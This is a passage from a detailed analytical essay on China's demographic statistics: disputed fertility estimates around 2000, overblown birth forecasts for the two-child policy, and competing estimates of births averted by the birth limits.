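*births now = (people aged x ÷ share of babies who live to age x) × e^(sum of the growth rates at all ages below x)*

The part in brackets gives the births of x years ago, and the growth rates adjust that number to give births now. Suppose there were 25 million births 20 years ago, and the number of people at every age under 20 shrank by 2 percent a year between two censuses. The growth rates add up to −0.4, so births now are 25 million × e^(−0.4), or about 16.8 million. The analyst can start from adults, whom nobody was hiding. If both censuses miss the same share of children, the omissions cancel out and the growth rates are still correct.

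If the second census misses a larger share of children, however, their number seems to shrink too fast and the estimate of births is too low. Cai and Goodkind disagreed about whether the 2000 census missed a larger share than the 1990 census. Cai compared the children in each census with the sample survey taken five years later, and concluded that the two censuses had missed similar shares. But he first scaled down the 1995 sample by about 8 percent and the 2005 sample by about 16 percent, because both seemed to contain too many middle-aged adults. Goodkind blames that excess on quirks in how adults reported their ages. Without the scaling, Cai's comparison shows the 2000 census missing about twice the share that the 1990 census missed.

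Yang and colleagues show how much fertility estimates depend on the count of children. With the censuses as published, the variable-r method gives a TFR of 1.58 for the 1990s and 1.68 for the following decade. Adding 10 percent to the number of children under ten in 2000 raises the first figure to 1.74 and lowers the second to 1.52. The estimated trend reverses because the extra children make growth look faster before 2000 and slower afterward.

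Two other sources were weaker. The first was the police household registers, which Zhai's group turned to in 2015. They should list every citizen, but parents often registered children late or not at all. The 2010 census found 13 million people without registration, most of them born outside the quota. Goodkind refused to use the registers for this reason. The second source, the commission's 2006 survey, showed the TFR rising from 2003, just as the commission was warning of a rebound. According to Gu and Cai, the sample contained too many married, rural and less educated women, who have more children. Guo Zhigang corrected for this and got a TFR of 1.4 for 2006.

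The table lists the results for the end of the 1990s. The last row is from the demographer Qiao Xiaochun, who reexamined the period using the 2020 census.

| Basis | TFR | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Births reported to the 2000 census | 1.22 | 2000 | Zhang and Zhao |
| Own-children method | 1.5–1.6 | 2000 | Retherford and colleagues |
| Variable-r method, censuses as published | 1.5–1.6 | 1990s | Gu and Cai, on Cai's estimate |
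| Mixed series, checked against the 2005 sample | 1.54 | 2000 | Goodkind |
| Births as adjusted by the statistics bureau | 1.70 | 2000 | Goodkind |
| Family planning commission, method unknown | 1.8 | 2000 | Goodkind |
| Later count in the 2020 census | Under 1.5 | Late 1990s | Guo and colleagues, on Qiao's estimate |

### How far apart the two sides were

Guo Zhigang was the first to argue, from the 2000 census, that the TFR had dropped below 1.5 in the late 1990s. Most Chinese demographers disagreed with him. Cai Yong and Gu Baochang reached similar or slightly higher figures and stressed that nearly every source indicated low fertility. Among their opponents, researchers close to the commission defended a TFR of 1.8, Zhai expected births to rise, and Goodkind argued that the low estimates omitted hidden children.

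Goodkind mainly disputed the reasoning behind the low estimates rather than their conclusion. His own series reaches 1.54 children per woman in 2000, within 0.1 of most of the estimates he criticized. He objected that some researchers had made no allowance for hidden children, which made their estimates 0.1 or 0.2 lower. By 2011 the commission's estimate was the outlier.

Marriage data provide another argument against 1.8, one that does not require counting children. Women married later in the 1990s, and childbearing outside marriage was rare. Yang and colleagues calculate that if married women had kept having children at 1990 rates, but women had been as likely to be married at each age as they were in 2000, the TFR would have fallen from 2.25 to 1.86. Later marriage alone would therefore have brought the TFR almost to the official figure. For 1.8 to be right, married couples would have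 had to go on having nearly as many children as before, in the decade when the government doubled the fines and made officials' careers depend on birth quotas. Some young women may have concealed a marriage from the census, but a great many would have had to do so for the official figure to be right.

### What the 2010 and 2020 censuses settled

The 2010 census counted 1.34 billion people and gave a TFR of 1.18. The population count mattered more, because it was lower than official forecasts had allowed for. If the statistics bureau had been right to add so many births each year for uncounted children, more of those children should have started to appear in the count as teenagers. The United Nations cut its figure for China's 2010 population by 13 million, as *Marriage Squeeze, Never-Married Proportion, and Mean Age at First Marriage in China* reports.

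The 2010 census put the TFR at 1.18, but a Hoover Institution paper on China's population in 2040 notes that the UN later thought the census had missed about 30 million people. The paper puts the consensus at around 1.6.

The 2020 census was better able to find unreported children because enumerators recorded identity numbers for the first time and checked them against birth certificates and household registers. By then every couple could legally have two children, so most parents had no reason to hide a child. *A reassessment of trends and rural–urban/regional differences in the total fertility rate* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2024) also cites an official undercount of only 0.05 percent. That figure is poor evidence that the count was complete, because the official undercount for 1990 was 0.07 percent, and Goodkind found that the 1990 census had missed up to 8 percent of children under five.

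Li and colleagues applied reverse survival to the 2020 census and got an average TFR of 1.64 for 2000 to 2020, as much as half a child above the rates recorded at the time. The researchers who had argued for higher fertility estimates were therefore right that families had hidden many births, many of them girls. Among people aged 20 to 40 in 2020, there were 108.9 men for every 100 women. *Overestimated SRB and Missing Girls in China* calculates from this ratio that about 7.3 million girls were missing from the 1980 to 2000 birth cohorts, rather than just unreported, mainly because of selective abortion and infanticide. The 2000 census had suggested 12.8 million.

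For the late 1990s, however, Qiao's re-estimate from the same census shows that Guo Zhigang was right. The commission's figure of 1.8 for that decade was wrong by at least 0.3.

Fertility in the early 2010s remains less certain. Li and colleagues estimate a TFR of 1.89 in 2012, but Yang and colleagues, writing before the detailed 2020 results were released, estimate 1.50 for the same year. If Li's group is right, fertility did rebound for a time under the old limits. In December 2007, Zhai forecast that an annual figure of 16 million would rise to 19 million by 2012. NZ Herald took this to be population growth, but 16 million matches the number of births. The statistics bureau first announced 16.35 million births for 2012, whereas Li's group estimates more than 18 million, which would make Zhai's forecast fairly close.

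Li's rates may be slightly too high. In the 2020 census, women aged 40 to 49 reported having had about 1.6 children each. Chinese women were postponing births for most of this period, so the TFR should have been below 1.6, but Li's average is a little above it. The women's answers are probably the best single guide, and they put family size well above what the 2000 and 2010 censuses implied and clearly below 1.8.

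### Why the limits lasted until 2013

For twenty years the government kept limiting births although fertility was already below replacement, partly because it was unsure how many children were being born. Because the limits gave people a reason to hide children, officials could blame hiding for every low figure. They assumed more hiding when the figure was lower, so no survey result could have changed their minds. The commission's adjustments imply that surveys between 1991 and 2006 missed an average of 25 percent of births, and 41 percent in one year.

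The commission also had a stake in the count. The government had created it in 1981 solely to control births, and the Open Letter of 1980 had suggested that the limits might end after about 30 years. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2018), in *Is Demography Just a Numerical Exercise?*, describe the commission as being in an "existential crisis" by the mid-2000s. It rejected low results even from its own surveys, and in 2006 its minister credited birth control with preventing 400 million births. Wang and Cai were critics of the policy and not neutral about the commission's motives. But the statistics bureau, which had no birth control programme to defend, broke with the commission in 2007 and published a TFR of 1.6 for 2005.

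The experts who produced the 1.8 estimate for the commission in 2000 warned that fertility was at high risk of rebounding and recommended only one small change, to let couples who were both only children have a second child. That March the leadership issued a decision on "stabilizing" low fertility, and the 2002 law followed. Caution looked sensible because population momentum was still increasing the population by about 5 per 1,000 a year late in the decade, long after the TFR had dropped below replacement.

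There was evidence against a rebound inside China. Since the mid-1980s the government had let rural couples have two children in a few areas, including Jiuquan in Gansu and Yicheng in Shanxi. Gu and Cai report that researchers who visited in 2005 and 2006 found fertility similar to or lower than that of comparable neighbours under the 1.5-child rule. In six counties of Jiangsu, a rich coastal province, only about a tenth of the women who were allowed a second child had one. Jiangsu was not typical of China, and a handful of pilot areas could not show exactly what would happen nationwide, but they were the only direct test of the rebound theory, and their results contradicted it.

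Around 2000, scholars and former officials formed a group to study how to phase out the limits. It came to include almost all of China's leading demographers, and in spring 2004 it sent a joint proposal to the commission and the top leadership. The government's own strategy group began work that year, and its report recommended no change. In 2005, Zeng Yi argued for letting every couple have two children while encouraging them to wait, which would have spread out the extra births. He thought couples were having 1.7 to 1.8 children, so his plan did not depend on the lowest estimates.

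This weakens the view that bad statistics caused the delay. Qiao argues that if policymakers had known in 2000 that the TFR was close to 1.5, they should have introduced a two-child policy then. Qiao may be right, but a TFR of 1.8 is also below replacement, and a government that accepted that figure could have reached the same conclusion as Zeng. The high estimate made it easier to do nothing, but other choices were still reasonable.

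Official language began to shift in September 2010, when Vice-Premier Li Keqiang spoke of keeping fertility at an "appropriate" low level. After the census results came out in 2011, many more social scientists joined Guo Zhigang in calling for change. In an August 2012 policy paper, Zeng urged the government to let all couples have two children as soon as possible. In March 2013 the government merged the family planning commission into the health ministry. Eight months later it announced the selective two-child policy.

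## The baby boom forecast for the two-child policy, 2013 to 2020

The selective two-child policy covered about 11 million couples, and few demographers thought it would cause trouble. In *在分歧中寻找共识*, a history of the debate, Wang Jun and Liu Junqiang (2019) list forecasts of about 1 million, 2 million and more than 3 million extra births a year, all from forecasters who thought China could absorb them. Forecasters disagreed mainly about the next step, letting every couple have two children. Some expected this to bring 24 million extra births in a single year, and others fewer than 6 million.

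### How to forecast extra births

An ordinary projection carries recent birth rates forward, which is little help when the law has kept most couples from having the births in question. Forecasters therefore calculated the extra births separately and added them to a projection without the policy change. With figures from 2014 and 2015, the calculation goes like this:

1. Count the couples who can newly have a second child. A census shows how many married women have exactly one child, and the forecaster subtracts those whom an earlier exception already covered. Shan (2015), in *New policy expected to bring spike in births, and then fewer*, reports a count of 91 million couples, 60 percent of them rural, by Zhai Zhenwu, who headed the China Population Association.
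2. Multiply by the share who want a second child. In a national survey of 2014, 78.79 percent of women registered as agricultural and 36.02 percent of other women said they did, according to Huanqiu's *专家:预计2028年人口将达峰值 不会超14.5亿*. That makes 43 million rural births and 13 million urban ones, or 56 million in all.
3. Spread the births over the following years. If 40 percent of them come in the busiest year, births rise by 22 million that year.

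In the same survey, only 11.52 percent of women in the agricultural group and 4.08 percent of the others had a definite plan for a second child. Using these shares in step 2 lowers the total from 56 million to 7.8 million, and the extra births in the busiest year from 22 million to 3.1 million.

The 40 percent is invented, and nobody published this exact calculation, but both answers are close to real forecasts. The higher one is near the 2014 forecast by Zhai's team. Wang Guangzhou of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who worked on the question for the family planning commission, expected 2.3 to 4.3 million extra births a year, and the lower answer is in the middle of that range.

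Local governments also estimated extra births from the number of newly eligible couples. Kankanews, a Shanghai news site, reports that the city counted 776,000 such couples in February 2016 and thought 60,000 to 120,000 extra births most likely over the next three to five years. This forecast implies that 8 to 15 percent of the couples would have another child.

In *全面两孩政策实施下的中国人口发展态势*, Wang Jinying and Ge Yanxia (2016) used a more elaborate model that grouped women by family type, age and number of children, but they still had to base the number and timing of second births on what couples said they intended.

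### Fifty million births in a year

Zhai, Zhang and Jin (2014), in *Demographic Consequences of an Immediate Transition to a Universal Two-child Policy*, asked what would have happened if the government had let every couple have a second child from 2012, without phasing in the change. They used a 2005 sample survey of 1 percent of the population to estimate how many only children China had in 2012, and from that how many families could have another child. They judged that women's desire for a second child was still strong. They projected 49.95 million births in the peak year and a TFR of about 4.5.

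China had never had anywhere near that many births. The highest total on record was nearly 30 million, in 1963, and the TFR had last been at 4.5 in the early 1970s. Such a rate is possible for a single year if couples who had waited ten or fifteen years all have their second child together, which would be an extreme tempo effect. Dividing the forecast births by the TFR gives about 11 million women at each childbearing age, which is roughly right. The team's mistake was to greatly overestimate how many of these women would have another baby, and how soon.

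The forecast's starting point is also odd. Wang and Liu attribute 24.25 million of the forecast births to the change in policy, which leaves 25.7 million that would have happened anyway. The statistics bureau was recording 16 to 17 million a year. Either Wang and Liu measured the extra births from a different base than Zhai's team did, or the forecast was about 9 million too high even without the policy change.

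Qiao Xiaochun of Peking University forecast a much lower range, 22 to 27 million births in the peak year and a TFR of 2.17 to 2.68. By October 2015 he expected births at the bottom of that range. He told a reporter, in Huanqiu's *全面二孩每年或新增人口800万 人口形势已转变* (2015), that the policy would add at most 6 to 7 million births a year, and that total births would peak at around 22 million and stay there for only a year or two before falling.

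Some forecasts after Zhai's were also very high. In 2016 Wang Kaiyong, Ding Jun and Wang Fuyuan, in *全面二孩政策对中国人口结构及区域人口空间格局的影响*, forecast 137.7 million children under five in 2020. That would have required at least 27.5 million births a year for five years. The statistics bureau recorded 77 million births in those five years, an average of about 15.4 million a year.

Wang and Liu note that by 2016 Zhai, working with two other colleagues, had lowered his forecast of the peak to 4.7 million extra births, less than a fifth of the figure from two years before.

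### The weak response to the 2013 rule

Shi Renbing (2014), in *“单独二孩政策”实施初期的出生堆积及其特点*, estimated that the selective policy would create a backlog of about 20 million potential births, and that couples would have around 60 percent of them, or 12 million, mostly in the first few years. But by the end of 2014 only 1.07 million couples had applied for permission to have a second child. Zeng and Hesketh (2016), in *The effects of China's universal two-child policy*, give the total by May 2015 as 1.45 million, or 13.2 percent of eligible couples.

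Some couples who applied to have a second child never had one. Guo Zhigang said that many scholars had not expected such a poor response.

Zhai's explanation, given at a commission meeting in November 2015, was that the 2013 rule mainly affected city dwellers, whereas most of the couples newly eligible under a universal policy would be rural and keener on a second child. The 2014 survey supports his view of what rural women wanted, but gives much less support for his view of what they would do, since barely one in nine had a definite plan. And the rural areas where the government had allowed two children since the 1980s, such as Jiuquan and Yicheng, had no higher fertility than their neighbours.

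Other demographers based their expectations on the weak response to the 2013 rule. Lee, writing for the business school CKGSB, reports that Yong Cai of the University of North Carolina expected far fewer than the 8 million extra babies a year that he said the government expected. Cai pointed out that the 2013 rule was supposed to bring 2 million extra births but had not produced even that many applications.

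Huang Wenzheng, a biostatistician and long-standing critic of the birth limits, based his forecast on the response to the 2013 rule. He began with 150 million one-child families. In 70 to 80 million of them, the child was 15 or younger, so the mother might still be able to have another. Excluding families covered by earlier exceptions left about 60 million. If one in ten had a second child in the first year, similar to the share that had applied under the 2013 rule, that would be 6 million births. Huang settled on a range of 3 to 8 million a year, with a middle estimate of 5 million, and forecast 20 to 25 million births in total in 2017. He Yafu, an independent demographer, used the same response rate to predict about 6 million applications and 4 million births.

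### Forecasts on the eve of the universal policy

At the commission's November meeting, Wang Jinying expected 2 to 5 million extra births a year for three to five years, with the total fertility rate (TFR) rising to about 2 and then falling back to 1.6 or 1.7. The commission's own forecast was similar. *Population Control* (2017), a report from the US government's Congressional-Executive Commission on China (CECC), gives it as 3 million extra births a year and a total of 17.5 to 21 million births a year from 2016 to 2020.

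Yang Ge (2016), in *“全面二孩”后的人口预期与政策展望*, expected at most 4 million extra births in the peak year and a negligible effect on population ageing and the labour supply.

| Forecaster | Date | Extra births a year (millions) | Births in the peak year (millions) | TFR at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhai and colleagues | 2014 | 24.25 at the peak | 49.95 | About 4.5 |
| Qiao Xiaochun | By October 2015 | 6–7 at most | 22–27 | 2.17–2.68 |
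| Huang Wenzheng | October 2015 | 3–8 | 20–25 | – |
| He Yafu | October 2015 | About 4 in the first year | – | – |
| Wang Jinying | November 2015 | 2–5 | – | About 2 |
| Wang Guangzhou | 2015 | 2.3–4.3 | – | – |
| Family planning commission | 2015–2016 | About 3 | 17.5–21 | – |
| Yang Ge | 2016 | 4 at most | – | – |
| Outcome | 2016–2018 | Roughly 1–2.5 | 17.9 | 1.7–1.8 |

The forecasters who expected the policy to produce few extra births were nearly right. Their forecasts of total births were much less accurate, because most of these forecasters added the extra births to a base of 16 or 17 million a year and assumed that the base would hold for a while.

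### The peak of 1.45 billion

Forecasts of the total population depended more on where fertility would settle than on the initial rush of births. Zeng and Hesketh, writing in *The Lancet*, assumed that over the following decade the TFR would rise from 1.24 to 1.67 in cities and from 2.01 to 2.15 in the countryside. The government planned for 70 percent of people to live in cities by 2030, and weighting the two rates by that split gives their national TFR of 1.81 for that year (0.7 × 1.67 + 0.3 × 2.15). They projected 1.88 for 2017.

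Their figure for 2017 was accurate by one series, which puts the TFR at 1.80 that year. But they expected fertility to stay close to that level for another thirteen years, and it fell to 1.3 within three. They projected that the population would peak at 1.445 billion in 2029, or at 1.399 billion in 2023 if the one-child policy continued. The population actually peaked at 1.41 billion in 2021, which was closer to the second projection even though the government ended the policy.

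Zeng and Hesketh wrote that China had become a low-fertility culture, that future fertility could not be forecast accurately, and that the new policy might do less than people expected. Even so, urban fertility rose by a third in the scenario they chose as most likely.

The Population Reference Bureau (PRB), an American research group, published three scenarios by its demographer Kristin Bietsch. If fertility stayed as projected under the old policy, China's population would peak at 1.42 billion around 2030. If fertility rose gradually to two children per woman by 2050, the peak would be 1.43 billion. If it rose to two immediately, which PRB called highly unlikely, the population would peak about five years later at 1.46 billion. PRB was right that the policy would make little difference, but it published no scenario in which fertility fell after the government relaxed the limits.

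Zhang Juwei of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences came closest. Three weeks before the government announced the universal two-child policy, he predicted that China's population would peak at 1.41 billion in 2025 (Fu, 2015, *Population to peak in 2025*). The population reached that peak in 2021, four years earlier than he predicted.

The government planned on the higher figures. In January 2017 the State Council's *China issues national plan on population development* (2017) put the 2030 population at 1.45 billion. Zhang, in *2030年中国人口将有哪些变化?*, summarizes the rest of the plan: 1.42 billion people in 2020, a peak around 2030, and a TFR that would gradually rise and stabilize at a "moderate level". In practice this meant 1.8. In March 2018, during the annual political meetings, Huanqiu (2018) quoted Zhou Haibo complaining that the two-child policy had failed to reach its expected TFR of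 1.8. The government was now trying to raise fertility to the same level it had tried to hold it down to in 2007.

Huang argued in Caixin Global's *Population Think Tank Pulls Wool Over Policymakers' Eyes* (2018) that the population goals were impossible. China had about 1.383 billion people at the end of 2016, so it needed to add 37 million in four years, or more than 9 million a year. With nearly 10 million deaths a year, that required at least 19 million annual births. Recorded births fell short, as Huang expected, averaging under 15 million a year from 2017 to 2020. The population still came within about 10 million of the 2020 goal because that year's census found roughly 10 million more people than the statistics bureau's annual estimates had implied, which was unrelated to the policy.

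### The projection of 14.33 million births for 2025

Yi reports a projection of 14.33 million births for 2025 but does not name the document it comes from. The most likely source is a volume of projections for the universal two-child policy that Wang Pei'an, a deputy director of the commission, published in 2016, but without a page reference this is a guess.

The figure of 14.33 million births in 2025 is consistent with official forecasters' assumptions at the time. By 2016 there was little doubt about the number of potential mothers. China had 7.92 million births in 2025, at a total fertility rate (TFR) of 0.96. The same women would have had 14.33 million at a TFR of about 1.74, which is slightly below the State Council's 1.8 and slightly above the 1.6 to 1.7 that experts at the commission's meeting expected after the rush.

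The projection therefore included a steep decline in births. Huang pointed out in October 2015 that the number of women aged 24 to 29 was due to fall from 73.87 million in 2015 to 41.16 million in 2025. The projected total of 14.33 million births allows for much of that fall, and almost all of the error is in the birth rate.

### What the statistics bureau recorded

The commission forecast at least 20.23 million births in 2017 and a peak in 2018. *China's Demographic Crisis Is a Reality* (2019), a Caixin Global article by Huang and the businessman Liang Jianzhang, gives the commission's range for 2018 as 20.82 to 22.94 million.

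The table compares these forecasts with the bureau's figures. The bureau revised its birth rates for the whole decade after the 2020 census, and the second column of totals is the revised rates multiplied by the average population. The counts of first and second children are from Caixin. Together with third and later children, they add up to the totals as first published. The 2019 figures by birth order are estimates. All numbers are in millions.

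| Year | Births, first published | Births, revised | First children | Second children | Commission's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 16.4 | 17.8 | – | – | – |
| 2014 | 16.9 | 19.0 | – | – | – |
| 2015 | 16.6 | 16.5 | 8.8 | 6.6 | – |
| 2016 | 17.9 | 18.8 | 9.8 | 7.2 | 17.5–21 |
| 2017 | 17.2 | 17.6 | 7.1 | 8.9 | At least 20.2 |
| 2018 | 15.2 | 15.2 | 6.3 | 7.6 | 20.8–22.9 |
| 2019 | 14.7 | 14.7 | 5.9 | 7.5 | 17.5–21 |
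| 2020 | 12.0 | 12.0 | – | – | 17.5–21 |

The revision makes the boom look smaller. The figures first published showed a clear peak in births in 2016. In the revised series, births were higher in 2014 than in 2016, and the average for 2016 and 2017 is only about 2 percent above the average for 2013 to 2015. The commission counted 18.46 million births in 2016, compared with the bureau's 17.86 million, and the revision suggests that the commission's count was more accurate.

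About 1 million of the 1.3 million additional births were first children, which every couple could already have, yet officials in 2016 took the increase as proof that the policy was working. CECC cites reports that some parents had waited for the new rule to avoid a fine. It also cites reports that others had waited for a reason unrelated to the policy, because 2016 was a Year of the Monkey, which is considered a good year for births in the traditional calendar.

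The policy's effect is much clearer in 2017, when second births rose by about 1.7 million and made up more than half of all births. First births fell by 2.7 million in the same year, mainly because there were fewer women in their twenties and they were marrying later. Between 2016 and 2019, first births fell by 40 percent. Second births were still higher in 2019 than in 2015, so the policy looks like a modest success if only second births are counted.

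Economists have since tried to isolate the policy's effect by comparing women it affected with women it did not. Ge Run and Shi Xinzheng (2023), in *全面二孩政策如何影响家庭生育决策*, attribute to the policy 14.8 percent of births in each year from 2016 to 2018, or about 2.5 million a year, and find no sign that the effect faded in that time. Fang and Liu (2026), in *Why Lifting Birth Quotas Cannot Reverse Fertility Decline*, use a 2017 fertility survey and find only 0.023 additional births per eligible woman over 2016 and 2017. That rate would mean about 1 million additional births a year among Zhai's 91 million couples, though those couples are not quite the same group as the study's eligible women.

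Recorded second births fall between the two. From 2016 to 2018, they averaged 1.3 million a year more than in 2015. This probably understates the effect, because the number of young mothers was falling and the selective policy had already raised the 2015 figure.

### Why the forecasts were too high

The commission also forecast 17.24 million births for 2018 without the universal policy. China had 15.23 million with the policy, so the commission's forecast would have been about 2 million too high even if it had assumed the policy would have no effect.

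The low end of the commission's forecast for 2018 was 5.6 million births above the recorded figure, and the commission expected 3.6 million of its forecast births to come from the policy. If the policy added about 1 million, as Fang and Liu's estimate implies, the commission overestimated the policy's effect by 2.6 million and births without the policy by 3 million. On Ge and Shi's estimate, those errors were 1.3 million and 4.3 million. Either way, more than half of the total error came from overestimating births without the policy, because the commission did not foresee how fast first births would fall.

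The forecasts of 2014 failed mainly because of how forecasters used surveys. Demographers ask women how many children they consider ideal, how many they plan to have, and, later, how many they have had. In countries with low fertility, the first number is usually the highest and the last the lowest. In a survey in Jiangsu, the ideal number was about 1.7 and the planned number only 1.3. A woman who thinks two children are best may have fewer because her husband disagrees, no grandparent lives nearby to help, or her flat has only one bedroom. Wang and Liu cite Wang Guangzhou's criticism that many forecasters had used the ideal number as an estimate of the births to come.

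Before 2010, surveys kept finding that Chinese couples wanted fewer than two children. Many demographers doubted this, because the family planning authorities ran the surveys and people might have been giving the approved answer. Surveys by other institutions later found an average ideal of 1.82 to 1.88 children. If that is a ceiling, a lasting TFR of 1.8 was never a cautious assumption, because nearly every woman would have had to have as many children as she thought ideal.

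Fang and Liu's results suggest that stated wishes contain useful information. Nearly all the extra births they find were to women who wanted at least two children, and fertility from 2016 to 2020 rose mainly in counties where desired family size was higher. Wanting a second child made a woman more likely to respond to the policy, but she was still unlikely to do so.

The size of the eligible group was another source of error. Forecasters started from 150 million one-child families, 91 million couples or 60 million couples, depending on whom they left out, and even the smaller counts included many women who were unlikely to have another baby. Wang Guangzhou estimated that just under 90 million women were newly eligible, of whom about 40 million were 40 or older. Fewer than 1 percent of these older women, and fewer than 0.4 percent of those in cities, definitely planned to have a second child.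 A forecast that applied a single percentage to the whole group therefore included millions of births to women in their forties.

The backlog of couples waiting to have a second child could raise births only temporarily. If 7.8 million such couples have their second child over three years, births rise by 2.6 million a year and then drop back, leaving only the second children of couples who have just had their first. Liang and Huang test for this effect by comparing second births with first births. About half of the women with one child intended to have another, so in a normal year there should be roughly half as many second births as first births. In 2017 there were 22 percent more second births than first births, which could not last once the backlog cleared.

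Several forecasters, including Qiao and Wang Jinying, treated the rush as temporary. The commission was slower to do so. In November 2016, the commission's Wang Pei'an said that births could soon reach 20 million a year, according to ChinaFile's *'Two-Child Policy' Driving Mini Baby Boom in China* (2016). That same month, a group of demographers urged the government to loosen the limits again within two years because the number of women aged 22 to 30 would fall by 40 percent in a decade, according to the South China Morning Post's *Call for China to further ease birth control policy*.

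The critics also forecast too many births. Huang's lowest forecast for 2017 was 20 million, almost 3 million too high. In 2019 he and Liang admitted that they had expected births to peak in 2017 and drop sharply only after 2018, but that both had happened a year earlier. They then predicted that births would fall below 10 million around 2027, which happened in 2022.

### What the 50 million figure did to policy

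Zhai's team wrote that a two-child policy would slow the ageing of the population and increase the future supply of labour. But they forecast that allowing all couples a second child at once would bring 50 million births, so they argued that the government should relax the limit in stages. In March 2015 the head of the population association was still defending this approach. He said that even if only 50 or 60 percent of the 150 million one-child families had another baby, the number of births would be very large, and that the selective policy would allow some of those births to happen first.

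The leadership announced the selective policy in November 2013 and the article came out in March 2014, so the article can't have caused the decision to start with that policy, though similar calculations may have reached officials earlier. More plausibly, the figure helped to justify the two-year wait that followed. Wang and Liu report that some scholars opposed an early universal policy in 2014 because they thought births could rise uncontrollably, but had dropped the objection by about 2015, after seeing how few couples responded to the selective rule.

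Zeng Yi (2015), in *尽快实施城乡“普遍允许二孩”政策既利国又惠民*, proposed another way to deal with a pile-up of births. He would let all couples have two children from 2016 but encourage those in poorer rural areas, where he expected the most demand, to wait a little. This would have protected maternity wards without keeping anyone under a one-child limit.

Waiting from 2014 to 2016 to let all couples have two children reduced births only slightly compared with the later decline. At 1 to 2.5 million extra births a year, a universal policy in 2014 would have brought forward or added perhaps 2 to 5 million births, and some of those couples had their child after 2016 anyway. The delay mostly affected women nearing the end of their childbearing years. Just under 50 million eligible women were aged 25 to 39, so around 3 million turned 40 each year. One woman close to 40 told The Paper, a Chinese news site, in an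 article republished by Huanqiu, that she could not wait any longer and that around the time of the leadership's meeting in October 2015 she had been losing sleep and refreshing the news every few minutes.

High forecasts probably did more damage after 2016, by making a limit of two seem generous. A demographer whose institute had made projections before 2015 recalls in Jiemian's *China's population bomb ticks on* that the results were "all over the place" and that the health authorities relied on the more optimistic ones. Officials who expected more than 20 million births a year had no reason to hurry to abolish the limits, and local governments kept enforcing them. CECC cites a report from Shaoyang, a city in Hunan, that recorded 2,320 birth-control operations in 2016, including 90 abortions. It also describes officials elsewhere who still said their aim was to maintain a low birth level.

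The commission did not admit the error for some time. Its officials said the increase in 2016 had met expectations, although it was well short of the 3 million extra births they had forecast. In July 2018 He Dan, director of the research centre that had belonged to the commission, wrote that the policy's results were "in line with expectations". The government kept the two-child limit until 2021.

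## The dispute over how much the birth limits lowered fertility, 2015 to 2026

Forecasters who expected a baby boom from the two-child policy assumed that the old limits had been holding births down. If couples would have had small families anyway, lifting the limits would have little effect on births. Demographers still disagreed about how much the limits had lowered fertility when the one-child policy ended, and the dispute grew more bitter afterwards.

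To count averted births, demographers have to estimate how many births would have taken place in China without the birth limits and subtract the number that did. The result depends largely on the path they assume fertility would have taken. China's total fertility rate (TFR) was about 2.2 children per woman in 1990. If it would otherwise have followed India's path, it would have been 4.0, and the limits lowered it by 1.8. If it would have followed Vietnam's path, it would have been 2.8, and the limits lowered it by only 0.6.

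Published estimates of total averted births vary just as widely, and those Goodkind lists for 1970 to 1990 run from 110 million to 400 million. The highest comes from assuming that women would have gone on having 5.8 children each for twenty years. Goodkind's own central estimate from 1992 is the lowest, and he now considers it too low because he had compared China with Singapore, Hong Kong and Taiwan, which were all far richer and more urban.

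The estimated effect also depends on which limits the demographer removes. Imagining a China that never limited births is different from imagining one that kept the two-child rules of the 1970s but never adopted the one-child policy. A good part of the dispute comes from people using a figure for one scenario to answer a question about the other.

### Where the 400 million came from

The official figure for births avoided since 1970 began as 338 million. It came from a study that the family planning commission sponsored in the late 1990s and one of its former vice-ministers headed. The researchers drew a straight line through the crude birth rates of 1950 to 1970 and extended it to 1998. *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy* (Whyte, Wang and Cai, 2015) gives official rates of 37.0 births per 1,000 people for 1950 and 33.4 for 1970. A line through those two points reaches 29.8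 in 1990 and 28.4 in 1998, which is almost exactly what the researchers used. They added up the yearly gaps between this line and the recorded births to get the total.

The crude birth rate had fluctuated widely, from 34.0 in 1957 to 18.2 in the famine year of 1961 and 43.4 in 1963, according to Wang and colleagues. A straight line fitted to such uneven data is a poor basis for projecting the next three decades, and this one implied almost no decline at a time when birth rates were falling across much of the developing world.

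In 2006 the commission's minister raised the estimate of births averted to 400 million. He counted from the start of the 1970s campaign to the end of 2005 and attributed the whole total to birth control rather than development. At the Copenhagen climate conference in 2009, a vice-minister repeated the number but started the count in 1980, which credited the one-child policy with the effects of the earlier campaign. The new version spread, and in 2014 *The Economist* ranked the one-child policy fourth among the actions that had done most to slow global warming.

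### The case for development

Whyte, Wang and Cai replaced the official straight-line estimate with the average birth rate of the 16 countries that had more than a million people and a birth rate between 30 and 38 per 1,000 in 1970, including Brazil, Thailand, Malaysia and both Koreas. None had compulsory birth limits. Their average birth rate fell from 35.6 in 1970 to 22.0 in 1998, when the official estimate was still 28.4. In a population of 1.25 billion, that difference equals about 8 million births a year.

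After 1980, China's economy also grew much faster than those of the 16 countries, so Whyte and colleagues think its birth rate would have fallen further than in those countries without birth limits. They give development "the lion's share of the credit" for the decline after 1980, and point out that China's Confucian neighbours reached very low fertility with voluntary programmes.

At least 70 percent of the fall in fertility since 1970 came before the one-child policy, and Whyte and colleagues think coercive enforcement played the dominant part in that earlier fall. Doctors inserted 6.2 million intrauterine devices in 1971 and 14.0 million in 1973, and female sterilizations rose by nearly 70 percent over the same two years. The 1970s campaign also reduced births in the 1990s, because fewer girls had been born in the 1970s to become mothers. An official who counts prevented births from 1980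 credits the one-child policy with this later reduction too.

The 70 percent figure is a weaker argument than it looks, though, because it shows when fertility fell but not what kept it from rising again. If part of the 1970s decline came from couples postponing births or obeying rules they resented, fertility might have risen again in the 1980s. A policy that prevented that rise would have averted births without causing any visible decline. Goodkind built his case on this possibility.

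### Three imagined Chinas

In 2017 Goodkind used the 16 countries from Whyte and colleagues' comparison to estimate the number of averted births, which they had not done. He started with China's 1970 population of 814 million and projected it by the cohort-component method, first with China's own fertility and then with the total fertility rate falling as it had in other places. He kept deaths the same in every version and left out migration, so the differences come almost entirely from fertility.

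| Path of China's TFR | TFR in 1980 | TFR in 1990 | TFR in 2015 | Population in 2015 (millions) | Averted by 2015 (millions) | Averted by 2060 (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's own | 2.24 | 2.21 | 1.60 | 1,349 | – | – |
| Vietnam's | 4.13 | 2.84 | 1.94 | 1,711 | 362 | 705 |
| Average of the 16 countries | 4.60 | 3.40 | 1.86 | 1,869 | 520 | 945 |
| India's | 5.19 | 4.00 | 2.40 | 2,289 | 940 | 2,095 |

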